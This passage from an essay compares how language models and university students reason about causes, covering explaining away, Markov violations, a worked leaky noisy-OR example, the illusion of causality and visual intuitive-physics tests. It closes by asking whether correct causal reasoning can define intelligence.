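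Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in nearly the same way in all eight. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was erratic when it answered directly and much steadier when it reasoned first. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made Markov violations more common, though still less common than in people. A chain of thought largely restored explaining away. But Dettki reported that it slightly weakened explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini, and that it made Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations worse.

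These random names are a fairer test than Yu and Zhou's placeholders on everyday questions, which removed information that any reasoner needed. Here the prompt still states every cause. No training text reports what u8jzPde0Ig causes, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro still explained it away. Its training data may well have covered explaining away, a textbook topic, but applying that principle to meaningless names is more than repeating a causal fact.

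Dettki and colleagues had no human answers for the prompts with random names or irrelevant text, so their finding that the models are more correct than people rests on the original stories.

### Were the students wrong?

In the grass example, only rain or the sprinkler could wet the grass, but the stories allowed other causes. Mobility can also be high because of good schools or a booming industry, and a large city doesn't guarantee it. A reader who allows for this *should* explain away less.

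How much less follows from a standard formula, the leaky noisy-OR, which Dettki and colleagues used in 2026. Let m be the chance that a cause, when present, produces the effect. Let b, the "leak", be the chance that something unmentioned produces it. If k of the two causes are present,

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m)^k

Suppose that each cause is present half the time, that m is 0.5 and that b is 0.4. The effect then occurs 40% of the time with neither cause, 70% with one and 85% with both. If the effect occurs and cause B is absent, the probability that cause A is present is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 64%. If B is present, it is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.7), or 55%. The table compares this reader with two who take the story more literally.

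| | b = 0, m = 1 | b = 0.05, m = 0.9 | b = 0.4, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if B is absent | 100% | 95% | 64% |
| A, if B is present | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| Explaining away | 50 points | 43 points | 9 points |

The last column gives about the same figure as the students, with no mistake in the reasoning. The values in the middle column are typical of the models that explained away strongly and kept the causes independent, for which Dettki reported leaks of 0 to 0.1 and strengths of 0.75 to 0.99. The 2026 paper measures how literally a reader takes the story by subtracting the leak from the average strength. Most models scored higher than people on this measure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to the maximum of 1.

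Reading a problem literally, as if the causes it lists were the only ones, can lead to worse judgments. A mechanic whose manual lists two causes of an overheating engine might rule out the first and conclude that it must be the second. A more experienced mechanic would think the second likely but keep looking, because he has seen engines overheat for reasons the manual doesn't list. Dettki and colleagues make the same point about using models where uncertainty is unavoidable, though they concede that their prompts didn't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes. A better test would state in half the stories that nothing else can produce the effect and in the other half that many other things can. A good reasoner should explain away strongly in the first half and weakly in the second.

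This defence only partly excuses the students. In 2025, Dettki and colleagues fitted values to the students' answers, and the averages imply that the effect occurs about 23% of the time when neither cause is present. A network with those average values explains away by about 18 points, twice as much as the students did. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over 48 people, but it suggests that the students explained away too little even by their own assumptions.

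Unmentioned causes of the effect can't justify the Markov violations either, since the formula keeps A and B independent whatever value the leak takes. An unmentioned cause of both A and B could justify them. For example, wealth might build cities and weaken religion. But the stories reversed the directions for some students, so beliefs of this kind should have raised some students' answers and lowered others'. Rehder and Waldmann found no significant effect of the reversal. The students apparently expected any two causes of the same thing to go together.

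There may be other reasons for weak explaining away. In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) used a story about three types of mosquito that carry an invented disease, Ling fever. If you have the fever and learn that an infected mosquito of the first type bit you, a bite from the second type becomes less likely. But if the two types rarely bite and nearly always bite together, learning about the first bite makes the second *more* likely. Based on answers from people recruited online, Cruz and colleagues suggest that explaining away may occur less when people assume that causes reinforce each other, or when the correct change in probability is too small to seem worth making.

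They also found that people struggled with evidence against negative evidence, much as people struggle with double negatives. For example, having no rash suggests that you don't have the fever, but learning that an infected mosquito bit you makes the fever more likely again.

A theory that Zachary Davis and Rehder published in 2020 explains both errors as results of thinking quickly. In their "mutation sampler", a person imagines a typical case, in which everything in the story is present or everything is absent, then changes one thing at a time and judges from the cases imagined along the way. The answers would be correct after unlimited steps, but after only a few, most of the imagined cases still look like the first one, so the two causes seem to go together. Dettki and colleagues fitted this theory in 2025, and their best estimate for the students was 3.7 imagined cases. The theory also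 improved the fit for three of the four models, but not for GPT-4o. This shows only that those three models' errors resembled the ones the theory predicts, not that the models imagine cases.

### Cures that do nothing

Language models have made another well-known human error, the illusion of causality. For example, someone takes a pill, feels better and concludes that the pill worked, without asking how many people recover without it. In psychology experiments, participants see patients one at a time, some treated and some not. Many participants judge the treatment effective even when both groups recover at the same rate.

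*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which the treatment made no difference to the recovery rate. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective". The median ratings were about 76 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini answered 0 in about a fifth of cases, Claude in under 5%, and GPT-4o mini in none.

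Carro and colleagues count any rating above 0 as an illusion, which is too strict. If 4 of 10 treated patients and 4 of 10 untreated patients recover, the drug could easily still be one that helps, and the scale has no ratings below 0 for a drug that harms. A careful statistician might therefore answer 5 or 10, but not 76. Knowledge of real medicines doesn't explain the ratings, because they were, if anything, slightly higher for invented diseases and drugs.

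Carro and colleagues take the results as support for the view that models only reproduce causal language without understanding it. But people make the same error, and few would draw that conclusion about people. Carro and colleagues collected no human scores of their own, did not ask the models for a chain of thought, and did not test later reasoning models. Their result shows that three models from 2024 did badly on this task when answering directly.

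### Towers and colliding balls

The collider stories describe causes in words, but the 2016 article put more weight on abilities that need no words, such as seeing that a tower is about to fall. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) tested models on intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology, three domains from that article. The researchers gave images to GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted image input, and to three smaller open models, and later added Claude 3 Opus.

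In the first test, 107 people judged 100 photographs of wooden block towers from the Facebook project behind PhysNet, a network that makes predictions about such towers. They were right 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V did significantly better than chance.

Another test showed a stack of 6 to 19 blocks and asked how many would fall if somebody removed the grey one. GPT-4V and Fuyu, a small open model, came close to people on this question. When the researchers asked how responsible the grey block was for the tower's stability, four of the five models each gave one fixed rating, either 50 or 100, for every picture.

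In a third test, arrows showed the paths of two balls that collided near a gate, and the question was whether ball B would have gone through the gate if ball A hadn't been there. This is a counterfactual about a single visible event, and people agree well on the answers. GPT-4V answered 100 to every picture. The intuitive psychology tests, which included judging whether one character was helping or hindering another, went no better. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues concluded that machines did "not quite" think like people yet.

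Much of this was probably due to errors in perception. Most of the models had trouble saying which way the balls were moving, although the prompt explained the arrows, and a model that gets this wrong can't work out what would have happened without the collision. Even the best model miscounted the blocks by more than one on average. The researchers also limited Claude 3 to between three and six tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning.

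These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are out of date. Later models such as GPT-5 still trail people on METER's counterfactual questions about short passages, but the stronger models are more accurate than people on the collider stories. One likely reason is that the collider stories state the causal structure, while METER's passages and the pictures leave readers to fill in part of it. People are used to doing this, and the habit may explain some of their "errors" on the collider stories.

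### Which meanings of "criterion" survive

University students are intelligent, yet these students committed Markov violations and explained away too little. Intelligence therefore can't require correct causal reasoning, even about three variables. It may still require some causal understanding, which the students had. They knew that each cause made the effect more likely and that seeing the effect was evidence for its causes.

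Correct causal reasoning isn't sufficient for intelligence either. The networks that Dettki and colleagues fitted always explain away and respect independence, but they are no more intelligent than the gas grill's equations.

Explaining away is quite a good sign of intelligence among language models. GPT-3.5 failed at it, the more capable GPT-4o managed it, and o3, which reasons at length, did it perfectly. But it is a bad way to rank machines against people. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the students on this test, while other people beat GPT-4V on the block-tower test, and neither result shows who is more intelligent overall.

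If causal reasoning is part of what "intelligence" means, the definition can't require correct answers, because people make causal errors and would then not count as intelligent. It also can't require typical human answers, because a model that improved by no longer committing Markov violations would then count as less intelligent.

Typical human answers do matter for the narrower aim of Lake and colleagues, which is to build machines that learn and think like people. By that standard, o3's perfect explaining away counts against it, just as a calculator's speed counts against it as a model of how children add. Collins and colleagues' later aim, a machine that is a good partner in thinking, requires knowing both the correct answers and how people typically reason. Suppose a doctor has found one cause of a patient's symptoms and still suspects a second because illnesses seem to come together.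 A good partner would tell her that finding the first cause makes the second less likely. It would also have to recognize when she suspects the second for a reason that isn't in the chart.
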